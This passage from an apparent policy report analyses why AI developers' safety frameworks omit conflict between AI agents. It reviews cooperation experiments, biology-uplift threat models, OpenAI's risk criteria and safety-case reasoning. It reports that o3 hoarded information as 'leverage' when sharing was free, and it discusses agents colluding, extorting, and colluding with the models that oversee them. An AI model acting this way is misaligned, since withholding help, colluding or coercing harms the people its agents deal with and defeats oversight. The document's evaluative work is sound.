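The third class complicates any simple score for cooperativeness, because the behaviour a tester would reward at the lake is the failure in a market. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. Some, such as private information and the difficulty of making commitments that others trust, are familiar from human disputes. Others depend more on the number of agents and how they are connected. For example, small errors can spread through a network, or agents can adapt to one another until the system becomes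 unstable.

They also explain why existing safety work would not cover conflict. Even if two companies each have an agent that does exactly what its owner wants, the agents can end up in a destructive dispute when the owners' interests diverge. An ordinary alignment evaluation of either agent alone may not reveal a problem.

Hammond and colleagues write that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation", which fits what the frameworks require but is slightly too strong, since some developers have run experiments with several agents. They give two reasons for the neglect: groups of advanced agents were still rare or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making a single system safe. Both reasons are plausible, and the first was probably the stronger in 2023, when developers were writing their first frameworks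 and selling chatbots that mostly talked to one person at a time. But both come from people who want more work on the subject, not from a developer explaining its own choice.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

The research grew quickly after that, as three studies from 2026 show. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers the most models. Felipe Affonso, of Oklahoma State University, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, including games of cooperation, trust, bargaining and competition. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told how many rounds there would be. Altogether, they made 826,990 decisions.

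The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition but differently in games of cooperation, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso emphasizes this 48-fold gap. The difference is real, but the ratio is a poor measure of its size because the two models faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, that played each other as well as a range of fixed strategies. Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only the fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and it played each combination only once. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano's rate doesn't, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent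 had cooperated.

The tenth and last round is revealing because nobody can punish a defection after it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, but did not cooperate at all in the tenth. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Average cooperation alone would not show this difference.

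Affonso also found large changes between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. By these figures, a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects in about 94% of cases instead of 50%, which is a little less than twice as often, not 33 times more often as Affonso warns. That is still a big change for a company that uses the model to negotiate with suppliers.

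Companies like that are the main audience for Affonso's tests. He made the games and data public so that others can repeat the tests on new models. He notes that no current deployment framework tracks whether a model's cooperativeness is stable from one version to the next.

### Changing the rules of the game

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked what would make selfish models cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models first played each game once, with nothing added to encourage cooperation. The recent models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated in a substantial share of games.

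Then they added one of four arrangements. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before. With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone has seen, such as cooperating only if both players delegate. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma described above, a contract under which any defector pays the other player 2 points solves the problem. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 1 point instead of 3, and a player who cooperates gets 2 whatever the other one does.

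The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on one another's proposals. The table gives the average result for six model set-ups over all four games. A score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average result | After users switch to better-earning models |
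|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation's weak results surprised Tewolde and colleagues because, in theory, each of the four arrangements can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. More information about other players even seemed to make the results worse. More encouragingly, the last column shows that competition favours the more cooperative models under repetition, mediation or contracts, although it drives them out when there is no arrangement. But mediation and contracts need someone to enforce them, which is easy in an experiment and may be hard between two companies' agents on the open internet.

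Tewolde and colleagues say that developers of agents can use the results to measure how well a model reasons about cooperation, and that people who design markets and other systems can use them to choose rules. A market designer could act on the table above without any developer changing its model, so part of the remedy for conflict between agents may lie outside release decisions.

Two of the models also appear in Affonso's study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. In CoopEval's single games, both defected almost always. The results don't contradict each other, because playing once for points differs from playing ten rounds. But a developer that wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is cooperative would get opposite answers from two sound tests.

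### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues removed the dilemma. One of them, Sid Black, works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their experiment, ten copies of one model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. Other agents hold most of the pieces, a public directory shows who has what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. The researchers instruct all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Agents lose nothing by sharing, so the right policy is clearly to ask for what they need, send what others ask for, and hand in finished tasks.

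A simple program that follows this policy completes about 204 tasks, and a model's score is the number of tasks it completes as a fraction of that total. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, the system makes all the requests, so the agents mainly have to share. In the other, the system does all the sharing, so the agents only have to make requests and submit their work.

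| Model | Normal version | System makes the requests | System does the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfect work when the system shared information for it, but very poor work when it had to share information itself. In its private reasoning before acting, o3 openly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of entries. It called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but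 was bad at asking for what it needed and at finishing tasks.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the normal version, but its output fell by two-thirds when the system made the requests automatically, even though this should have made the work easier. Perhaps the many automatic requests changed how it behaved. Yadav and colleagues also found no link between general capability and performance, but they could easily have missed one because they tested only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier.

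Even so, this is the most useful of the three designs for a developer because it distinguishes a model that can't cooperate from one that can but doesn't, and these two problems need different fixes.

### What the research lacked

Researchers had no agreed set of tests for cooperation. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their field had no broadly accepted benchmark. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards and found only two that involved several agents: a business simulation and a group of finance tests. Researchers keep inventing new tasks and scores for each study. In *The Collaboration Gap*, for example, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes in pairs, with each partner seeing about half the map, and scored how close they got to the exit. Most models did worse with a copy of themselves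 than alone, sometimes because one partner gave the row first and the other read it as the column. This is a good test of miscoordination, but nobody can compare its scores with Affonso's cooperation rates.

The lack of a standard can't have been decisive, though. Developers adopted biological tests while using different tests and baselines, apparently without waiting for agreement.

The lack of a specific catastrophe to prevent was probably a bigger obstacle. Shevlane and colleagues set out to prevent harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives. Chan and colleagues opened with the Second World War and climate change as examples of failed cooperation, but did not explain how a model's choices in their stories could lead to a disaster of that kind. Hammond and colleagues came closer, with examples that included military settings and extortion, but the conflicts they cover also include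 a quarrel over a shared lake. A safety team would still have had to work out which conflicts were severe enough to count as catastrophes.

No release decision depended on the results either. Melting Pot helped researchers choose between training methods, and the studies of 2026 offer guidance to companies that buy or build agents. Chan and colleagues wanted testing before deployment, but did not propose what result should lead a developer to hold a model back. Affonso tested models through interfaces open to outside customers, after the developers had decided to make the models available. ARC, by contrast, had access to GPT-4 before its release.

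It is harder to establish whether any developer had a team responsible for cooperation results, because companies rarely publish such details. Developers did employ people who knew the subject. DeepMind staff co-wrote the 2020 agenda and built Melting Pot, Microsoft researchers worked on the maze study, and people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2025 report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, helped fund three of the researchers who wrote CoopEval. None of these papers mentions a team that had to report such results before a release. This is only an inference, but cooperation most likely stayed with the companies' research staff, who could publish a worrying result but had no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

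## Threat models and the criteria for admitting a risk

Before a developer can test for a catastrophe, someone has to describe how it would happen. For biological weapons, the standard description includes an actor who wants to do harm, the harm, and the obstacle that stops the actor today. Testers then measure the model's uplift, which is how much it helps the actor overcome that obstacle.

### From a threat model to a test

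In OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, the actor is a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the harm is a terrorist attack with a known type of biological or chemical weapon. A model meets the threshold if it gives novices enough of the expert knowledge and laboratory help they lack to make the weapon. In the "Critical" threshold, the actor is either an expert developing a new and highly dangerous weapon or the model itself, connected to equipment and completing the whole process without human help.

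Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is close to OpenAI's "High". According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, it covers people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The notes also record that Anthropic thought its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed it.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old version was about helping moderately resourced teams that already had experts, while the new one is about replacing specialists. It adds that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The new version is probably easier to test, because testers can compare the model's work with a specialist's instead of estimating how much a whole team would gain.

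The actor also determines how testers should set up the model. OpenAI tries to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get the model to do, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and check whether the model can use relevant tools itself. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can then add slower studies, including laboratory trials.

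### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

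Participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Three of their five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) made up the core sequence, which models how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

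Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had completed the step.

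So few people finished that Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. It suggests that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But plausible values range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help.

The trial could not rule out an effect that a safety team would care about. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

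The trial also could not show what skilled users or newer models would achieve. In the group with access to models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, so it is probably the laboratory study that Anthropic supported and found inconclusive.

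Computer-based tests have found much more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. On three of the four sets where experts had also been tested, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also measured success differently, and answering a question correctly is much easier than completing weeks of laboratory work.

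Earlier laboratory evidence was thinner. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials with only eight and ten participants. Anthropic had activated its stricter safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, before Hong and colleagues' participants had started work. So developers acted on biology before they had good measurements of uplift, but with a clear account of the harm and of what to measure.

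### Filling in the blanks for a conflict

The same steps are harder to apply to conflict between agents. Suppose two states each use an AI agent to advise on a border incident. One agent recommends moving troops closer as a precaution. The other interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. Both governments follow the advice and end up in a war that neither wanted.

| Part of the threat model | A novice with a known weapon | Two agents in a border crisis |
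|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with basic technical training who wants to cause mass harm | None, since neither government wants a war |
| Harm | A biological or chemical attack | A war |
| Present obstacle | Lack of expert knowledge and laboratory help | Officials who hesitate, check reports and call the other side |
| What to measure | Help beyond what other tools provide | How much more often crises escalate with agents than without |

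The harm is easy to specify. The obstacle is too, at least in this example, because testers can describe the checks officials make today and ask whether agents would skip them.

But there is no attacker, so testers have no guide to how hard to push the model. In a biology test, they try to get as much help from it as a determined novice could. In the crisis scenario, they could tell the agents to be cautious, to protect the national interest or to win at any cost, and each instruction would probably produce a different result. A developer could then dismiss a bad result, or a critic a good one, by arguing that the instructions were unrealistic.

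The war also has several causes, including both agents, their instructions and the officials who followed their advice. Testers can isolate part of one model's contribution by replaying the simulated crisis with a different model on one side. If war becomes much rarer, the original model contributed to it, at least against that opponent.

To measure uplift, developers would also need a baseline. OpenAI's baseline for biology is the set of tools available in 2021, but a government in 2021 would have relied on human advisers, who also misread their rivals. Teams of experienced officials playing through the same crisis would be a sensible but expensive comparison. Researchers have not agreed on any baseline, so two developers could run the same simulation and disagree about whether their agents had made war more likely.

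Some conflicts do have an attacker. A criminal could set thousands of agents to threaten companies' purchasing agents until they pay. The obstacle today is the time it takes to threaten each company, and the uplift is the number of additional companies one criminal can extort. This is an ordinary misuse threat model, and a developer could write a test for it without new theory. But it doesn't cover the border crisis or most of what cooperation researchers study, where all the parties would prefer to avoid conflict.

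*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes collusion between agents among its seven risk areas. It defines collusion as agents working together to trick targets out of money or sensitive information. This has culprits, victims and a loss, so most parts of a threat model are easy to specify. None of the seven areas is about conflict between agents.

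### Whether a risk needs an attacker

The missing attacker is a tempting explanation for why frameworks leave out conflict. If it were the main reason, though, frameworks should include risks with a human attacker and exclude those without one. OpenAI's choices in April 2025 don't follow that pattern:

| Risk | Needs a human attacker? | Place in OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
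| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Tracked | Models could make attacks by non-state groups more likely and frequent |
| AI self-improvement | No | Tracked | The risk is plausible, new and potentially irremediable |
| Autonomous replication | No | Research category | The threat model is not mature enough |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research category | Full study of nuclear weapons requires classified information |
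| Persuasion | Yes | Removed | The risk does not fit the definition of severe harm |

AI self-improvement is the clearest counterexample, because the threat model doesn't require anyone, including the AI, to want harm. OpenAI fears that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than its staff can identify and control them. Similarly, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) called for extra protections for models that could do complex AI research on their own, so that development would not outpace Anthropic's ability to deal with the risks.

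Autonomous replication, which ARC had tested in GPT-4 under the name of self-proliferation, doesn't need a human attacker either. A person could order a model to replicate, but OpenAI's definition also covers a model that acts on its own initiative. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, autonomy was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion. In 2025 OpenAI split autonomy into three parts, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and moving replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) to the research categories. OpenAI plans to make replication a tracked category again if further evidence emerges.

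Persuasion has an obvious attacker, such as someone trying to manipulate an election, but OpenAI removed it from its safety framework, arguing that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company now relies on rules against political manipulation and investigations of how people misuse its products.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction later in 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. METR quotes the company's general method, which is to trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it, but quotes no specific reason for adding manipulation. The two companies knew about much the same danger, so the presence of an attacker cannot explain their different decisions. They may have disagreed about how severe the harm could be, or about whether testing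 before release would help.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back, in the separate document that covers its legal obligations. There, it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than evaluating it beforehand. The same argument could apply to conflict between agents, since much depends on which agents a model meets and what their users have told them to do. OpenAI has not made that argument, but its treatment of persuasion is the closest thing to a documented reason for leaving conflict out.

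A risk can enter a framework without involving a human attacker, and a risk that involves one can still be removed. An attacker probably makes inclusion more likely, since biological or chemical weapons and cyberattack are much more common than automated AI research in the twelve frameworks METR compared. It may matter more that a developer can assess weapons knowledge, hacking and AI research by testing one model, while the outcome of a conflict also depends on the other agent.

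### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI published its criteria for tracking a risk in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It described them in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* as a way to identify the capabilities it should prioritise preparing for. A risk has to meet all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
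- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools (such as those of 2021) without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to repair it.

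These criteria can't explain why OpenAI first left out conflict, because OpenAI wrote its original framework in 2023 and added the criteria in 2025. It may have chosen them partly because they fitted the risks it already meant to track. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework influenced the criteria. They may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework.

### How conflict between agents measures up

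OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of whether conflict between agents meets these criteria, so any judgment has to come from outside the company. It also depends heavily on the conflict. A border crisis has the strongest case for meeting the criteria, while disputes over a shared lake or a supply contract have much weaker ones.

The border crisis has a causal path that anyone can follow, and the wording of the "plausible" criterion requires little more than that. Like the biological threat model, the path depends on people making terrible choices. Governments would have to give agents a large role in military decisions, and officials would have to accept bad advice. A sceptic could reasonably object that the danger then comes more from the governments' decisions than from the model. A bigger problem is that OpenAI seems to apply the criterion more strictly than its wording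 suggests, since it thought the threat model for replication was too immature to track. Less threat modelling has been done for conflict, so OpenAI would probably reach the same conclusion about it today.

Agents' cooperation is already **measurable**, and Yadav and colleagues even separated agents that couldn't cooperate from those that could but didn't. Advocates of cooperation evaluations can also point out that developers track biological weapons risk even though the laboratory and computer-based studies give very different results on uplift.

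The case against is stronger here than for any other criterion. OpenAI's wording calls for capability evaluations, but any competent military adviser is able to recommend a strike, so that ability doesn't distinguish a dangerous adviser from a safe one. The danger depends on how often an adviser recommends a strike when it shouldn't, which is hard to establish if such failures are rare. An agent that wrongly escalates one crisis in 200 has about a 60% chance of getting through 100 simulated crises without a single failure. Results also change with the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had opposite results in Affonso's study and CoopEval, and nobody has shown that either result predicts behaviour in a real crisis.

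A war could easily meet the severity criterion by killing thousands of people. Commercial conflicts fit it less well. If a failed negotiation between two companies' agents costs $10,000, it would take ten million such failures to cause $100 billion of damage. That total isn't impossible in an economy where agents do most of the bargaining, but it would build up from many small losses, whereas safety teams usually plan for a single disaster.

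OpenAI's document on legal obligations sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it. An agent that autonomously extorted another company's agent could therefore fall under a risk that OpenAI already lists, if the damage were large enough. A severe case of conflict would probably fit into OpenAI's existing rules most easily under this definition.

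**Net new.** A sceptic can argue that wars, threats and broken agreements aren't new risks, because people can already bring them about without AI. State programs can also make biological weapons without a language model, but a novice probably can't, and OpenAI meets the criterion by specifying the novice as the actor. For agents, the new element would have to be speed or scale. A crisis that escalates before any official can intervene might count as new, and so might one person threatening ten thousand companies at once. Advocates would then have to show that current software can't already do the same, which raises the baseline problem again.

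OpenAI requires a harm to be **instantaneous or irremediable**. Deaths in a war are both. Most commercial conflicts fail this criterion, because companies can replace their agents, renegotiate or go to court. The lake is somewhere in between, because the owners could stop fishing and restock it, but a natural fishery might not recover. OpenAI has not always required certainty that a harm is irremediable, since it admitted self-improvement as only "potentially irremediable".

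The case for admitting the border crisis is therefore good on severity and immediate harm, reasonable on plausibility and arguable on novelty. It is weak mainly on measurement. Ordinary bargaining fails on both measurement and severity, and better tests would not change its severity. Treating both as a single risk called "conflict" makes the border crisis harder to admit, because a developer can reject the whole category by pointing to its mildest cases.

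OpenAI could include the border crisis in its research categories without waiting for better measurement. For these categories, it commits to developing threat models, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI defines one of them, "undermining safeguards", as both an ability and a propensity, and the category already covers collusion between a model and the models that oversee it. Such collusion matters to OpenAI because it could defeat the protections against the risks OpenAI tracks.

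## Thresholds, safeguards and what a score must show

Once a risk is in a framework, the developer needs a test result it can use to decide what to do next. Tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks were designed to provide this. A cooperation score is harder to act on because it changes with the model's partner and the test's wording, and because developers control few of the remedies for conflict.

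### From a test to a release

Most frameworks follow the same rule:

1. Elicit: testers draw out the most the model can do in a dangerous field.
2. Compare: the developer compares the result with a capability threshold.
3. Decide: if the model is below the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary protections. If the model has reached it, the developer adds the safeguards that the framework requires, or holds the model back if it can't.

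Full elicitation takes substantial resources, so developers first check whether a model needs it. METR quotes several of these checks. G42, for example, presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public tests than another company's model that is definitely below that threshold. Magic promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models passed 50% on a coding benchmark.

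When developers run the full tests, they try to match what an attacker could achieve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for testing models without their safety training, because attackers might use prompts to bypass a released model's restrictions or steal its weights. OpenAI treats the results of even its best attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better tools and prompts.

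Developers' reported practice varies more than their policies suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at which elicitation methods eight developers had reported for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported several, such as Google DeepMind giving its model 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Meta's framework commits it to elicitation. They may have done work they didn't report, but outsiders can't give much weight to a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability.

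Deciding whether a result crosses a threshold usually takes judgment. Microsoft defines its thresholds qualitatively to keep some flexibility, and METR notes that xAI and Magic are unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

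OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches its Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The company applied this rule to Astra before it had confirmed the rating.

Developers differ on when they would hold a model back. G42 would restrict a release it couldn't protect, and pause further development if it couldn't secure the model's weights. Anthropic weakened its position in February 2026 and would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

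### The inability argument

This rule is useful because a low score can justify a release by itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this reasoning an inability argument, which holds that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers were still relying mainly on inability arguments in November 2024, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024).

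*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, compares inability with other arguments by giving different reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who can't walk (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security service might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

To make an inability argument, a red team lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause a disaster. It then designs "proxy tasks", which are safe to run and which any model able to carry out those plans could also complete. One example is scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to developing bioweapons. Testers also train the model on demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the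 plans either.

That conclusion is sound only if the training reliably brings out hidden abilities, the model does not gain the missing ability after release, and the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who might misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues rate dangerous-capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to stop working for much more capable systems.

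The risk of a particular harm is roughly the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a model can't help with a weapon, it adds almost nothing to the chance of success, so the developer doesn't need to know who might try. But almost any agent that can make an agreement can also break it, so the developer would have to show that the model will hardly ever do so.

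If a model keeps its word in all of 1,000 test negotiations, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Even if the tests were a fair sample of real negotiations, the model could still break up to about 3,000 agreements when customers use it for a million negotiations. A high cooperation score can show that defection is rare under the conditions tested, but not that the model will never defect.

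Training on demonstrations doesn't help measure cooperation either. If testers train a model to perform a dangerous task and it succeeds, they learn that the ability was within reach. But training a model to defect alters the tendency they wanted to measure, and they mostly learn that training can change its behaviour.

A bad cooperation score is more informative than a good one. If a model threatens its partner in one of every 20 ordinary negotiations, the developer has found a problem, however well the other 19 went, whereas in a weapons test the model's failure at the task reassures the developer. A developer could delay a release because of a bad cooperation score without ever treating a good one as proof of safety.

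A model's inability to do something can be hard to separate from its tendency not to do it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an example of an argument from limited capability. But a model that refuses such requests may still be able to carry them out, and users sometimes get around refusals. Anthropic's case for safety under its misalignment threshold already includes evidence about tendencies, so frameworks can include trustworthiness arguments, but these need much more support from other protections.

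### A score that changes with the market

Suppose a framework requires a model to cooperate at least 60% of the time on average. An invented model cooperates 95% of the time with copies of itself and 30% of the time with other models. If *c* is the share of its partners that are copies, its average cooperation rate in per cent is:

95*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 + 65*c*

The average reaches 60% when *c* is 30/65, or about 46%.

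| Share of partners that are copies | Average cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | Fails |
| 40% | 56% | Fails |
| 50% | 62.5% | Passes |
| 60% | 69% | Passes |
| 80% | 82% | Passes |

Now suppose the model meets partners in proportion to their market share. If a rival's launch cuts the model's share from 60% to 40%, the model goes from passing to failing without any change to its weights. The rule also favours the largest developer, whose agents meet the most copies of themselves. If developers can choose the test partners, they can pass by including more copies of their own model.

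Measurements of biological uplift have a milder version of this problem, which OpenAI avoids by keeping its baseline fixed at 2021. Cooperation testers could similarly keep scores comparable by using a fixed panel of partners. But as the models on the panel aged, they would become a poor guide to the agents the tested model actually meets.

Testers could also drop the average and require a minimum score with every partner. The invented model would then fail at any market share because of its 30% score. But a strict minimum would also fail models that sensibly stop cooperating with defectors. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after its opponent had defected, and a model that cooperated regardless would be easy to exploit. A more useful measure is how often a model cooperates with partners that have cooperated so far. Developers would still have to test new combinations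 of agents as they appeared. Clymer and colleagues warn that their safety arguments suit single systems or small collections and are generally impractical for large ones.

### Cooperation, collusion and coercion

A developer knows that a higher score on a weapons test indicates more danger. A higher cooperation score could be good or bad, because two agents that keep a price-fixing agreement would score as well as two that keep to agreed fishing limits.

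Testers could partly solve this by measuring what happens to people outside the agreement, but they would then have to decide whose losses count and which agreements are legitimate. A model acting for a supplier should cooperate with a rival to share a lorry and reduce costs, but it should compete with that rival rather than form a cartel. A single minimum rate of cooperation would therefore reward some behaviour that developers want to prevent.

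Coercion is a further complication because making credible promises and making credible threats take the same skill, as Dafoe and colleagues recognised. Understanding the other side's needs better can help an agent find a fair bargain, but it can also help the agent work out what the other side most fears losing. An agent that is good at extortion could therefore get the highest score on a test that rewarded these skills.

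Biology is also dual-use, and OpenAI describes its tracked categories that way. But a developer can allow ordinary biology while blocking detailed help with weapons. Allowing bargaining while blocking extortion would be much harder, because a threat can look like an ordinary commercial warning. Telling a supplier that you will switch to a competitor unless they deliver by Friday is normal business, while telling them that you will release their private data is blackmail, and many real cases fall between the two.

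### Changing only the units

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. If both cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. The researchers then multiplied every penalty by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties.

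In standard game theory, this only changes the units, like quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. Yet cooperation changed in all five models. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the ten scales and applies the invented 60% threshold to them.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Result at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | Depends on the scale |
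| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | Depends on the scale |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | Always passes |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | Always fails |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | Always fails |

Two of the five models would pass or fail depending on an arbitrary choice by the testers. The study also told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. The interrogation story may be part of the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police.

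The study tested Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite, which are small, cheap models, and their developers' strongest models may be steadier. It used five languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while telling players to maximise a reward, so it provides only weak evidence about the effect of language itself. The evidence on scale is stronger because the researchers compared games whose prompts were otherwise identical, 10,000 in all. Testers could get a more stable score by averaging over many wordings and scales, but they would still need to know which of these resembled the model's actual work.

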